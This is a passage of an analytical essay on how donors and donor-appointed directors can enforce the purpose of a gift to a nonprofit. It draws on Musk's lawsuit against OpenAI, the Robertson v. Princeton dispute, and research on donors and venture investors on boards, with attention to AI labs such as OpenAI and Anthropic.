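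The most striking evidence was in Greg Brockman's private notes. After Musk's ultimatum in September 2017, Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to continue as a nonprofit. In November, after they had reassured him again at a meeting, Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a "b-corp" here meant a for-profit company with a public purpose). He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

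Brockman may only have been thinking aloud in his notes. OpenAI didn't announce its for-profit arm until 16 months later, and by then the founders had more reason to think donations wouldn't be enough. Gonzalez Rogers wrote only that the notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive. But Musk was co-chair of OpenAI when Brockman wrote the notes, and he saw them years later because he had sued. A court can order people to hand over notes that a director wouldn't see.

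The lawsuit also revealed a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. After Altman had shared plans for a commercial venture, Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Open Philanthropy was one of those donors, and it isn't publicly known whether Karnofsky had heard about the plans by then.

### Gifts through an intermediary

OpenAI also argued that Musk couldn't sue because he hadn't given it the money himself. His first contributions went through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI while it waited for its tax exemption. Later ones went through donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor who pays into such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money. The donor can advise the fund on which charities to support, but the fund doesn't have to follow that advice.

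OpenAI relied on a 2022 case in which Philip Pinkert sued Charles Schwab over fees taken from his donor-advised fund. The appeals court ruled against him because he had kept the right to advise on gifts and the fees hadn't taken it away. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's situation was different because he was suing the charity that ended up with the money, and he had used his right to advise the funds to send it there. Neither side could point to a time when an intermediary had failed to pass on the money as he asked.

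This part of the ruling matters to other donors because many wealthy people give through these funds. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a large share of charitable trusts would have become harder to enforce if the intermediary had removed Musk's standing. A careful donor would still want the terms in a letter to the lab itself, since a recommendation to Fidelity doesn't prove that the lab agreed to them.

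Her rulings help donors but don't settle the law. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. She is also a federal trial judge interpreting California law, so neither California's courts nor judges in other states have to follow her. A donor in a state that still applies the older rule might not get as far in court as Musk did.

### Why Musk lost

Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began on 27 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. He went to trial accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit they ought to return), and Microsoft of helping with the breach.

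On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reproduces. The form's instructions were to stop there if the claims were late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. So nobody has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, or whether OpenAI broke it. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim, The Mendocino Voice reported.

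The jury was only advisory, because judges normally decide claims of this kind. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and formally adopted it two days later. According to DW, she said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and both sides drew conclusions which that finding doesn't support. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*) that he believed his client would have won if the jury had reached the trust claim. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had quickly seen the lawsuit as an after-the-fact contrivance, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), but the jurors could find that Musk was late without thinking he had invented anything.

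### How the dates worked

A limitation period is the time someone has to bring a claim. It was three years for Musk's trust claim, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and two years for his unjust enrichment claim, because he based that claim on an unwritten agreement. The period starts when the person discovers the wrong or has good reason to discover it.

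Musk filed his lawsuit on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew enough before 5 August 2021. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he did. The cutoff was August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, three years before Musk added the company to his lawsuit.

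The January ruling describes several events from which he might have learned enough for the time limit for suing to begin. This table shows when the limit would have expired if it had begun with each event.

| Event | Date | End of three years | End of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk began to suspect the founders were swindling him | 2017 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm | August 2018 | August 2021 | August 2020 |
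| OpenAI announced the for-profit arm | March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2021 |
| Microsoft announced it was investing $1 billion | July 2019 | July 2022 | July 2021 |
| Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI | September 2020 | September 2023 | September 2022 |
| Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2025 |

Only the last date would have saved either claim. Musk argued for that date on the grounds that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. In 2019, Altman sent him the announcement of the for-profit arm and wrote that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit". But OpenAI had capped profits at more than $250 billion, and it moved all its employees and substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. There was no evidence that Altman had told Musk any of this.

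That argument got Musk a trial, but he lost. The jury may have thought that when he complained publicly in 2020 that OpenAI had become the opposite of open, he knew enough to ask his lawyers about it. The verdict form doesn't show which event persuaded them.

The result leaves other donors with a difficult choice about when to sue. In 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the new company, and OpenAI said its mission came before investors' returns. A donor who sued then might have been told that nothing had gone wrong yet, but one who waited to see how the arrangement worked could have been too late. Limitation periods are useful because memories fade and investors put money into a company on the assumption that its structure is lawful. But they work best when there is a single obvious breach, and a lab can move away from its original purpose over several years without one.

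### Where the appeal stands

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, but he doesn't appear to have done so yet. Normally nobody can appeal until the court has decided every claim, and the judge set aside his competition claims for a second phase. On 19 May his lawyers asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase so that he could appeal immediately. According to a Mondaq article written after 10 August, she hadn't done this and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal.

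As late as 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. That doesn't mean he has given up, because his deadline won't start to run until there is a judgment to appeal against. (Musk's company xAI has taken OpenAI to the Ninth Circuit, but in a different case, about trade secrets.)

The dispute could also end in a settlement. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. According to MLex (2026), his task covers "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", which seems to include the trust claim.

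If Musk appeals, he will probably find it difficult. The date when someone learned something is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought an appeal on this kind of point would succeed only in very rare circumstances. The advisory jury may not make much difference. Shari Diamond, another law professor, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though she thought using a jury helped the outcome look legitimate. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove that there was a trust and that OpenAI had broken it.

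### How a board seat could weaken the donor's case

No court has decided how these rules apply to a donor with a director on an AI lab's board. Based on Musk's case and general law, the seat seems likely to make a late lawsuit even harder for the donor to justify.

A board seat is useful to a donor largely because a director hears about some changes before the public does. But if the director's knowledge counts as the donor's, the donor's time to sue may also start running earlier. Suppose Karnofsky saw the plan for the for-profit arm in August 2018, when Altman sent Musk the draft terms. A three-year limit would have expired in August 2021, probably while Karnofsky was still on the board. If the time started with the public announcement in March 2019, it would have expired about six months after he left. Open Philanthropy would have had to sue the lab while its own executive director was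 helping to run it, or soon after he left.

Open Philanthropy might have replied that Karnofsky couldn't tell it what he knew. Under general agency law, an employer is usually treated as knowing what its agent knows about the agent's work, but not when the agent owes someone else a duty to keep the information secret. Directors owe the lab such a duty. The argument would have been difficult to make, though, because Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy. It also wouldn't have covered anything OpenAI had announced.

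An insider's messages can help both sides in court, as in the case of Musk's former colleague Shivon Zilis. Altman and Brockman passed some of their 2017 assurances to Musk through her, which supported his claim that they had misled him. (Contrary to the January ruling, she was not yet a board member.) OpenAI's lawyers highlighted later messages in which she appeared to keep Musk informed. These helped OpenAI because its defence depended on what he knew and when. The jurors gave no reasons, so her messages may not have affected the verdict.

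Zilis also approved the 2023 deal with Microsoft, which Musk said had alerted him to the alleged wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers didn't treat her approval as Musk's consent when she sent the case to trial. Doing so would have been odd, since Musk had no right to appoint Zilis. A donor's case is weaker if a director it appointed approved the decision. If Karnofsky voted for the for-profit arm, OpenAI could have argued that Open Philanthropy had accepted it, particularly if Open Philanthropy then paid another instalment without complaint.

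The donor could reasonably answer that directors vote as they think best for the lab, so their votes aren't promises on behalf of whoever proposed them for the board. But a jury might find it hard to believe that a donor objected to a plan its own chief executive had supported.

A director's other conduct can also weaken a later lawsuit. OpenAI argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival AI business. This defence can defeat a claim if the person suing behaved badly in the same matter. The jurors didn't reach it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but it gives a donor with a board seat another reason to keep its other interests well away from the lab.

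Donors can reduce some of these risks. In California a claim on a written contract normally has a four-year limit, so a signed grant agreement would give the donor more time than Musk had. He would have missed that deadline too if his time began in 2019. A donor who becomes worried can ask the lab for a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they talk. The director can ask the secretary to record in the minutes a vote against the change. The donor can also ask for a term in the grant agreement that the director's knowledge and votes don't count as the donor's, although the lab might refuse it and a court might not give it full effect.

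### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI than Musk did, and without a trial. OpenAI wanted to avoid a legal fight with either state over its restructuring, so both could ask for changes before the restructuring went ahead. In October 2025 they conditionally agreed not to oppose the plan.

The conditions keep the nonprofit in control of the company and put the mission first in safety decisions. They also let the nonprofit's safety committee require OpenAI to reduce risks or stop it from releasing a model. The committee's chair and at least one other member of the nonprofit's board must stay off the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of some major changes to its governance.

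A donor in 2017 would have welcomed these terms. The power to stop a release is stronger than any power described in what Open Philanthropy published about its grant, and with advance notice Open Philanthropy would have learned of a new structure before the other directors approved it. It had a director who might have heard about such changes, but it had no published right to be told.

An attorney general also has several legal advantages over a donor. Nobody can challenge the attorney general's standing to protect a charity's assets. The office can demand a charity's records without having a seat on its board. In California it generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so if the time started with OpenAI's announcement in March 2019, it would run until March 2029, seven years after a three-year limit expired. (Having accepted the 2025 restructuring, the office would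 presumably need a good reason to go back to the earlier one.)

But attorneys general act for the public and may not want what the donor wanted. They could be satisfied with a lab that keeps its mission and gives its nonprofit a valuable stake, even if the donor thinks the lab is developing AI much too fast. They also have many other responsibilities, and their elected successors may care less about AI. The conditions are also an agreement between OpenAI and the states, so a donor can complain to the attorneys general if OpenAI breaks them but can't easily enforce them itself.

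California's Attorney General can also authorise a private person to sue on the state's behalf, which could help a donor who has no standing. The donor would have to persuade the office that the case serves the public, and would normally pay for it. An early, well-documented warning would be more persuasive than a complaint made years later, but the donor's director may have promised the lab to keep the documents needed for it confidential.

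## How funders' seats have worked at other organisations

The closest precedent outside AI involves Princeton University and the Robertson family, who held three of the seven seats on the board that oversaw their gift. That was a larger share than Karnofsky had at OpenAI, where he never held more than a quarter of the votes. The Robertsons' board was also responsible only for the gift, so its members should have found it much easier to track how the money was spent. The family still came to believe that Princeton had misused a large part of the gift, and sued in 2002.

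### The Robertsons' gift to Princeton

In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million for the graduate program of Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School, which taught public and international affairs. The money went to a new body, the Robertson Foundation, whose certificate stated a fairly definite purpose. *Poisoned Ivy Fight at Princeton Escalates Over Use of a Family's Gift* (Hechinger and Golden, 2006) reports that the purpose was to strengthen the US government by training people for government service, with "particular emphasis" on international relations.

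Princeton appointed four of the Robertson Foundation's trustees and the family appointed three. Marie Robertson's husband Charles, a Princeton graduate, chaired the board for its first 20 years. After he died in 1981, Princeton's president chaired it. According to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008), federal tax law required the university to have the majority because the foundation was a "supporting organization", a charity that exists to fund another charity and that the donor's family may not control.

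As long as Princeton's four trustees on the foundation's board voted together, they could outvote the family's three. Charles Robertson told the tax authorities in 1970 that Princeton controlled the foundation, according to a commentary in Forbes (2007) that gives the university's side. But in a 1979 letter to his son William, quoted by Capital Research Center, which sides with the family, he wrote that he had wanted a separate foundation because of the need for "family and independent guidance" on how it managed and spent the money. The two statements are compatible if he expected Princeton to listen to the family and accepted that it could outvote them.

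Charles disagreed with Princeton about the purpose almost from the start, because he thought too few graduates were going into government. In 1972, while he was chairing the board, he wrote to the university's president, William Bowen, that federal service in international affairs "emphatically always will be our goal!" Bowen says he shared Charles's distress, but thought the Vietnam War had put students off government and that the school had to broaden its activities to keep attracting good students. The school's dean, who ran the program Charles was paying for, didn't share his aim. In a confidential memo the same year, the dean objected to the assumption that an American institution owed its highest loyalty to the US government.

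Hechinger and Golden report, using Princeton's figures, that of the 1,923 people who finished the program between 1973 and 2005, 12% took a first job in the international side of the federal government and another 10% worked elsewhere in it. The head of an association of such schools said this was typical of the best programs with an international track. The Robertsons got an excellent school of public affairs, but it probably didn't send many more people into the foreign service than its competitors did. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which of these they were paying for.

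The fund's growth made the narrower purpose harder to achieve. It was worth about $900 million by 2008, nearly 26 times the original gift. Kathryn Miree, a fundraising consultant quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hard Lessons From Princeton’s $900-Million Donor-Intent Lawsuit* (2014), doubted that Princeton could have used it all productively to prepare the school's students for government jobs. There were cheaper things it could have tried, though. Doug White, who wrote a book about the case, points out that the application form didn't even ask whether students were interested in working for the government. (William Robertson suggested the book to White and paid him for two months while he considered it.)

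### What the family's trustees could see

The family's trustees knew roughly where the graduates went, but less about how the money was spent. Under the usual arrangement, Princeton spent what it thought the program needed during the year, and the foundation reimbursed it at the end. The trustees were therefore reviewing spending that the university had already decided on, and they depended on the university to describe it accurately.

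It didn't always do so. On 4 April 2002 the university's secretary, Thomas Wright, warned its new president, Shirley Tilghman, that a document the Robertsons would soon receive showed $750,000 from the fund going to tuition for students outside the Wilson School and to other purposes. Wright thought this would "greatly upset" the family and said the university should decide quickly whether to disclose it. Princeton then removed the spending from the document. It later told Hechinger and Golden that the omission was inappropriate and a rare misstep.

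Tilghman had also recognised a wider problem with the board that spring. According to a letter in the Trenton Times (2006) giving Princeton's side, she took responsibility at her first meeting as the foundation's president for updating its procedures and making it more transparent. The letter says she then did both, despite opposition from members of the family.

The family sued that July. They made most of their allegations about spending later, after their lawyers had gone through Princeton's financial records. In Milgram's *Amended lawsuit claims university diverted $100 million*, William Robertson says the university had used $22 million of the foundation's money on buildings and programs without telling the board or asking it to vote. About $13 million of that paid for one building. Princeton called the family's claims unsubstantiated and misleading, and complained that the family was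 quoting documents out of context.

| Matter in dispute | What the family's trustees knew before they sued |
|---|---|
| Too few graduates entering government | Charles Robertson had complained about it since the early years |
| Charges for the depreciation of buildings | The accounts showed a charge every year |
| $22 million for buildings and programs | Nothing beforehand, according to the family |
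| Tuition for students outside the school, 2000–2002 | Princeton removed it from the document meant for them |
| Moving the investments to Princeton's own managers | They knew about the plan and opposed it |

According to Princeton, the last item led to the foundation's first disputed vote, 41 years after it was founded. The two sides may have mostly got on well until then, or the questions they disagreed on may never have come to a vote, as the family's account of the buildings suggests.

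The majority had a reasonable case for overruling the family on the investments, because following the wishes of a donor's trustees doesn't always protect the donor's money. Three trustees, including William Robertson, had been managing hundreds of millions of dollars as volunteers. After the university's investment company took over in January 2004, the fund grew from $561 million to more than $900 million by June 2008, even though Princeton was withdrawing more than $20 million a year for the program. The fund then lost a good deal in the financial crisis.

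### How much Princeton misspent

The family's accountant, Michael McGuire, put the total "diversions" at $207 million, a number Princeton rejected. For some items, the total includes the investment gains that the foundation would have made if Princeton had never taken the money. For example, McGuire thought Princeton had overcharged the foundation $3.8 million for the depreciation of buildings since 1965. With investment gains, that becomes about $41 million.

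This makes some comparisons misleading. Capital Research Center's *Should Donors Give Up on Giving to Universities?* (2009) says that $207 million of the $330 million the foundation spent between 1996 and 2002 was improper. But the $207 million includes lost investment gains, which aren't spending, and some claims that went back to the 1960s, so it isn't a share of the $330 million.

A trustee might see the depreciation charge, for example, and not understand it. The foundation had paid for the building, so in McGuire's view Princeton had no loss of value to recover. He thought the foundation was like someone who buys a car with cash and then pays for it again in instalments. Princeton replied that the charge was mislabelled and covered maintenance, which it was entitled to charge for. It conceded that similar charges for equipment were inappropriate. These came to about $1 million over the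 years, or about $16 million with growth.

Princeton's broader defence was that the trustees had approved the method. In 1965 the board adopted a formula that combined charges with offsetting credits to give a "fair approximation" of the program's cost, according to Princeton University's *Excerpts from Princeton’s March 13 filings* (2006). The university argued that it was unfair to pick out the charges and ignore the credits. That seems right as accounting, but the family gave up a lot when it agreed to an approximation, because a trustee who wanted to know what the gift had paid for then had to understand the whole formula.

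No court ruled on the total. In October 2007 the judge ordered Princeton to repay only $62,500, for a transfer it admitted making in error, and left nearly everything else for trial.

### How the seats affected the lawsuit

The judge's preliminary rulings in the Robertson Foundation lawsuit are useful because the donor's side had board seats but lost votes. Princeton University's *Judge issues preliminary rulings in Robertson Foundation lawsuit* (2007) summarises them, but Princeton won on several points, so the emphasis may favour its own side.

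The family wanted the court to make Princeton's trustees prove that their decisions were fair. The judge refused, because everyone had agreed at the beginning that the university would control the board. He would defer to the board's majority unless the family could show a conflict of interest in a particular transaction. Without one, the family would have to prove that the spending was completely outside what the certificate allowed. The certificate allowed a lot, because its stated purpose included "auxiliary services, plans and programs". The family also wanted to remove Princeton from the foundation altogether, but the judge said he could justify that only in "the most egregious and nefarious of circumstances".

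The family's long service on the board also counted against them. William Robertson had been a trustee since 1974 and his relative Robert Halligan since 1982, and Princeton argued that they had never objected to the spending until they sued. The judge barred claims over building depreciation from before the 1996 financial year, because the foundation had disclosed the charge every year. He left open whether claims over several other kinds of spending were barred too. The case shows how a seat can hurt a donor who sues late, because the family's trustees had received the information in time, even if they hadn't grasped what it meant.

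But the seats also helped the family. The Washington Examiner's *Princeton faces trial on charges of violating donor intent* reports that the judge wrote it would be disloyal to conceal from the board material information that might show an expense didn't deserve reimbursement. Princeton therefore had a duty to be candid with a board that included the family. An ordinary donor who receives an annual letter from a charity may have no such protection.

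In 2007 Princeton returned $782,000 that it had spent on graduate fellowships between 2000 and 2002, apparently under the program that Wright had warned about. A university spokeswoman told the Sun Journal that it did so only because officials hadn't properly notified the board. Princeton still maintained that the fellowships were a legitimate use of the gift, because they supported students in economics, politics and sociology, fields closely linked to the school. The family's lawyer, Frank Cialone, complained that on this view Princeton could "do this again tomorrow" as long as it told the trustees. He was right that the concession was limited. The duty of candour would have let the family object to the spending, but they had only three of the seven votes and couldn't have stopped it.

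### The 2008 settlement

The two sides settled in December 2008, a month before the trial was due to start. They agreed to dissolve the Robertson Foundation and transfer its assets to Princeton. The university would keep using the money for the graduate program but would have sole control, so the family lost all three of its seats. Under the terms in Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), Princeton now decides how to interpret the gift's purpose.

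In return, the family recovered $40 million of legal fees and received $50 million, plus interest, for a new charity to prepare students for government service. The payments ran until 2018. Ollwerther, in *Robertson lawsuit settled*, gives the fullest account of where the money came from, which was mostly the original gift:

| Paid from the Robertson Foundation's assets | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
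| The family's legal fees | $40 million |
| The family's new charity | $50 million |
| Interest on the payments to that charity | $10 million |
| Princeton's legal costs not covered by insurance | $25 million |
| Total | $125 million |

The $125 million in payments would take about 18% of the assets, which Princeton assumed at the time were worth at least $700 million. About half of the $125 million went on lawyers. Freeman (2009), who advised the family during the lawsuit, describes the settlement in *The Robertson v. Princeton Case* as Princeton paying $100 million, the largest award ever over a donor's intentions. His description leaves out that the money came from the disputed fund.

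Both sides claimed success. William Robertson said he regretted nothing and that the new charity would carry on the mission his parents had chosen. Tilghman said Princeton had achieved its main goal of deciding for itself how to educate people for public service. Princeton clearly did better on money and control. The family's $50 million was about 7% of the fund. Princeton's general counsel said the family had never before offered to settle for less than seven times the $50 million.

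The lawsuit may have changed Princeton's behaviour more than the settlement did. Anne-Marie Slaughter became the school's dean two months after the family sued. She introduced programs that placed students in federal jobs and appointed more specialists in international affairs. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, had written in 1993 that the school was drifting from what Charles Robertson wanted, but he told Hechinger and Golden that it was doing a better job under Slaughter. Princeton also set up an office to check that it spent gifts as donors had intended. The university might have made these changes without the lawsuit, but the family had been complaining from its board seats for decades, and the clearest improvements came after it sued.

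Tilghman thought the original arrangement worked well while the donor was alive and could explain what he meant. By her account, the trouble began when William Robertson started to reinterpret his father's wishes. Pablo Eisenberg, who commented on Freeman's paper, goes further and says that Charles and Marie never complained about the use of their money, but Charles did complain in letters from the early 1970s. He seems to have become happier later, and wrote in 1976 that the school had "never been in stronger hands". But the school didn't adopt his narrower view of its purpose while he was there, even though he kept his seat and his chair throughout.

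### How donors without seats fared

It is hard to know what Princeton would have done if the family had held no seats, but another gift to the university gives some idea. The Danforth Foundation gave Princeton $1 million for religious work on campus in 1959. In 2003 an employee concluded that Princeton was moving much of the income into its general budget. The foundation asked for an accounting only in 2006, after the Wall Street Journal told it about the employee's findings. Princeton's auditors thought the employee was mistaken, and Tilghman said the university had always followed the terms. Whoever was right, the foundation apparently did not learn of the employee's conclusion for three years.

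Josephine Newcomb gave Tulane University $3.6 million around 1900, mainly to support a women's college named after her daughter. Tulane abolished the college in 2006. According to Capital Research Center, a Louisiana appeals court decided that her requests were only suggestions, not binding conditions. The Robertsons did better than Newcomb's heirs. Their separate foundation and its certificate kept their gift attached to one graduate program for 47 years, and the family's trustees were among the plaintiffs, which probably made it easier to get into court. Because the family had both board seats and a written purpose, the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

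In 2001, Jane Fonda gave Harvard $6.5 million for a center on gender and education and promised another $6 million. She had no board seats and no foundation like the Robertsons'. When she became dissatisfied with Harvard's progress, she cancelled the pledge and persuaded the university to return the money she had already given. It took her about two years, compared with more than 40 for the Robertsons. Returning money for a center that barely existed was presumably easier for Harvard than giving up a fund that supported an established school would have been for Princeton. Even so, a donor who acts early, before paying the full pledge, seems to be in a stronger position than one who has three board seats but no more money to withhold.

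### Donors on nonprofit boards

The Robertson case was unusual in ending in a huge lawsuit, so it can't show how donors' seats normally work. Jeffrey Callen, April Klein and Daniel Tinkelman reported in 2003 that nonprofits with major donors on their boards tended to look more efficient on measures such as the share of spending that went on administration. They thought this was consistent with major donors using board seats to monitor the organisations they support.

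The association could also have other explanations. Donors may prefer charities that are already well run, and those charities may be better at persuading donors to join the board. A charity that receives a few large gifts may also need fewer fundraisers than one that relies on thousands of small ones. The researchers didn't assign donors to boards at random, so the association doesn't show what taking a seat would change.

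A more basic problem for a donor who cares about a particular purpose is that the measure doesn't show which programs received the money. If a charity spends $10 million, including $1.5 million on administration, 85% goes to its programs, and that share stays the same when managers move $1 million from one program to another. Princeton could have spent the whole Robertson fund on economics students without looking less efficient. An AI lab could likewise cut its safety team, spend the savings on larger models, and report the same share of spending on research.

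Directors who are donors may also do less monitoring than researchers assume. O'Regan, in *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?*, used data on nonprofits in New York City and found some evidence that executive directors push their boards towards fundraising in place of monitoring. Executive directors have an obvious reason to do this, because board members who spend their time asking friends for money bring in income and have less time to question how the organisation is run. Such a board is likely to recruit major donors, so a donor's presence may show only that the board is good at raising money.

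### Investors on start-up boards

The evidence on start-ups is better because researchers can use changes in investors' involvement over time. Start-ups are also closer in size to a young AI lab. *More than Money* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reports that venture-backed companies have a median of five directors, mostly venture capitalists and independent outsiders.

If investors sit on boards to supervise managers, they should take more seats when supervision matters most, such as when the chief executive changes. In *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms*, Lerner (1995) found that the number of venture capitalists on the board rises around those changes while the number of other outsiders stays the same, so general board growth doesn't explain the increase. He also found that venture capitalists are much more likely to sit on the boards of nearby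 companies, which makes sense if supervision requires frequent visits.

The result doesn't show whether the investors' extra seats improved anything. The investors may have joined the board to help choose a new chief executive, or they may have gained seats first and used them to dismiss the old one. Either way, they could add directors when they needed them, which a donor with one seat usually can't do. Karnofsky had already left OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman.

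Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, came closer to measuring what an investor's attention achieves. This is hard to measure because good investors choose good companies, which would probably do well even if the investors never visited. Ideally, a researcher would take existing investments and randomly make some of the investors more involved. Bernstein and his colleagues used new airline routes as a substitute. A new direct flight between an investor's city and a company's city makes it easier for the investor to visit, but the airline didn't open the route because of that company.

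Their data covered 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investment firms between 1977 and 2006. New air routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of investor and company by an average of 126 minutes, which can let an investor fly home the same day instead of staying overnight. The researchers compared changes at these companies after the new route with changes at others over the same period. They also allowed for economic conditions in both cities each year, since a local boom might produce both new flights and more inventions.

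| Outcome | Effect of the new route |
|---|---|
| Number of patents | 3.1% more |
| Citations per patent | 5.8% more |
| Chance of a stock market listing | 1.0% higher |
| Chance of a listing or a substantial sale | 1.4% higher |

These effects are modest, but the change that caused them was also small. A company that would have produced 100 patents produces about 103 because its investor saves two hours on a trip. The effects came mainly from lead investors, who do most of the supervising, and not from the company's other investors. In a separate survey of 306 venture investors, almost 90% said they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight. Together these findings are fairly convincing evidence that the visits mattered.

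The most useful evidence for a donor is that visiting in person makes a difference. Karnofsky's planned weekly visits would have given him an advantage that many investors lack. But the flights changed how easily investors could visit, not whether they had a seat or a vote, so an adviser who visited as often might have had much the same effect.

The investors in the study also wanted roughly what the managers wanted. Both do well if the company invents something valuable and sells its shares at a high price, so managers have good reason to take an investor's advice. But donors often want something that costs the organisation money. Investors also usually have contractual rights and can refuse to fund the company's next stage of growth. The study can't show how much their visits would achieve without that power.

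The result is also hard to apply to an AI lab because the study counts more patents and better-cited patents as success. A donor who worries that AI is advancing too quickly might see a 3.1% increase in a lab's inventions as a drawback of the seat. If Karnofsky helped OpenAI as these investors helped their companies, with good advice and useful contacts, he may have made it more capable without making it any safer.

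### Open Philanthropy's link to Anthropic's board

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was a director of Anthropic in the company's early years and left the board in May 2024. Unlike Karnofsky's seat, his was linked to an investment rather than a gift. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was one of several people who bought shares in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser was therefore not a donor's director in the sense used here, and it isn't publicly clear which shareholders, if any, he was there to represent.

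His influence is even harder to trace than Karnofsky's. Anthropic adopted its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in September 2023, when he was on the board, and withdrew it in February 2026, after he had left. Nothing he is known to have said or done connects him with either decision. The timing would fit his having helped to defend the pledge, but by 2026 Anthropic was also a far larger company under much more commercial pressure, which could also explain the withdrawal.

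Muehlhauser also had a conflict of interest, through no fault of his own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the brother-in-law of Karnofsky, a senior colleague of Muehlhauser's at Open Philanthropy. If the board had considered dismissing Amodei, Muehlhauser would have had to decide whether to vote against him.
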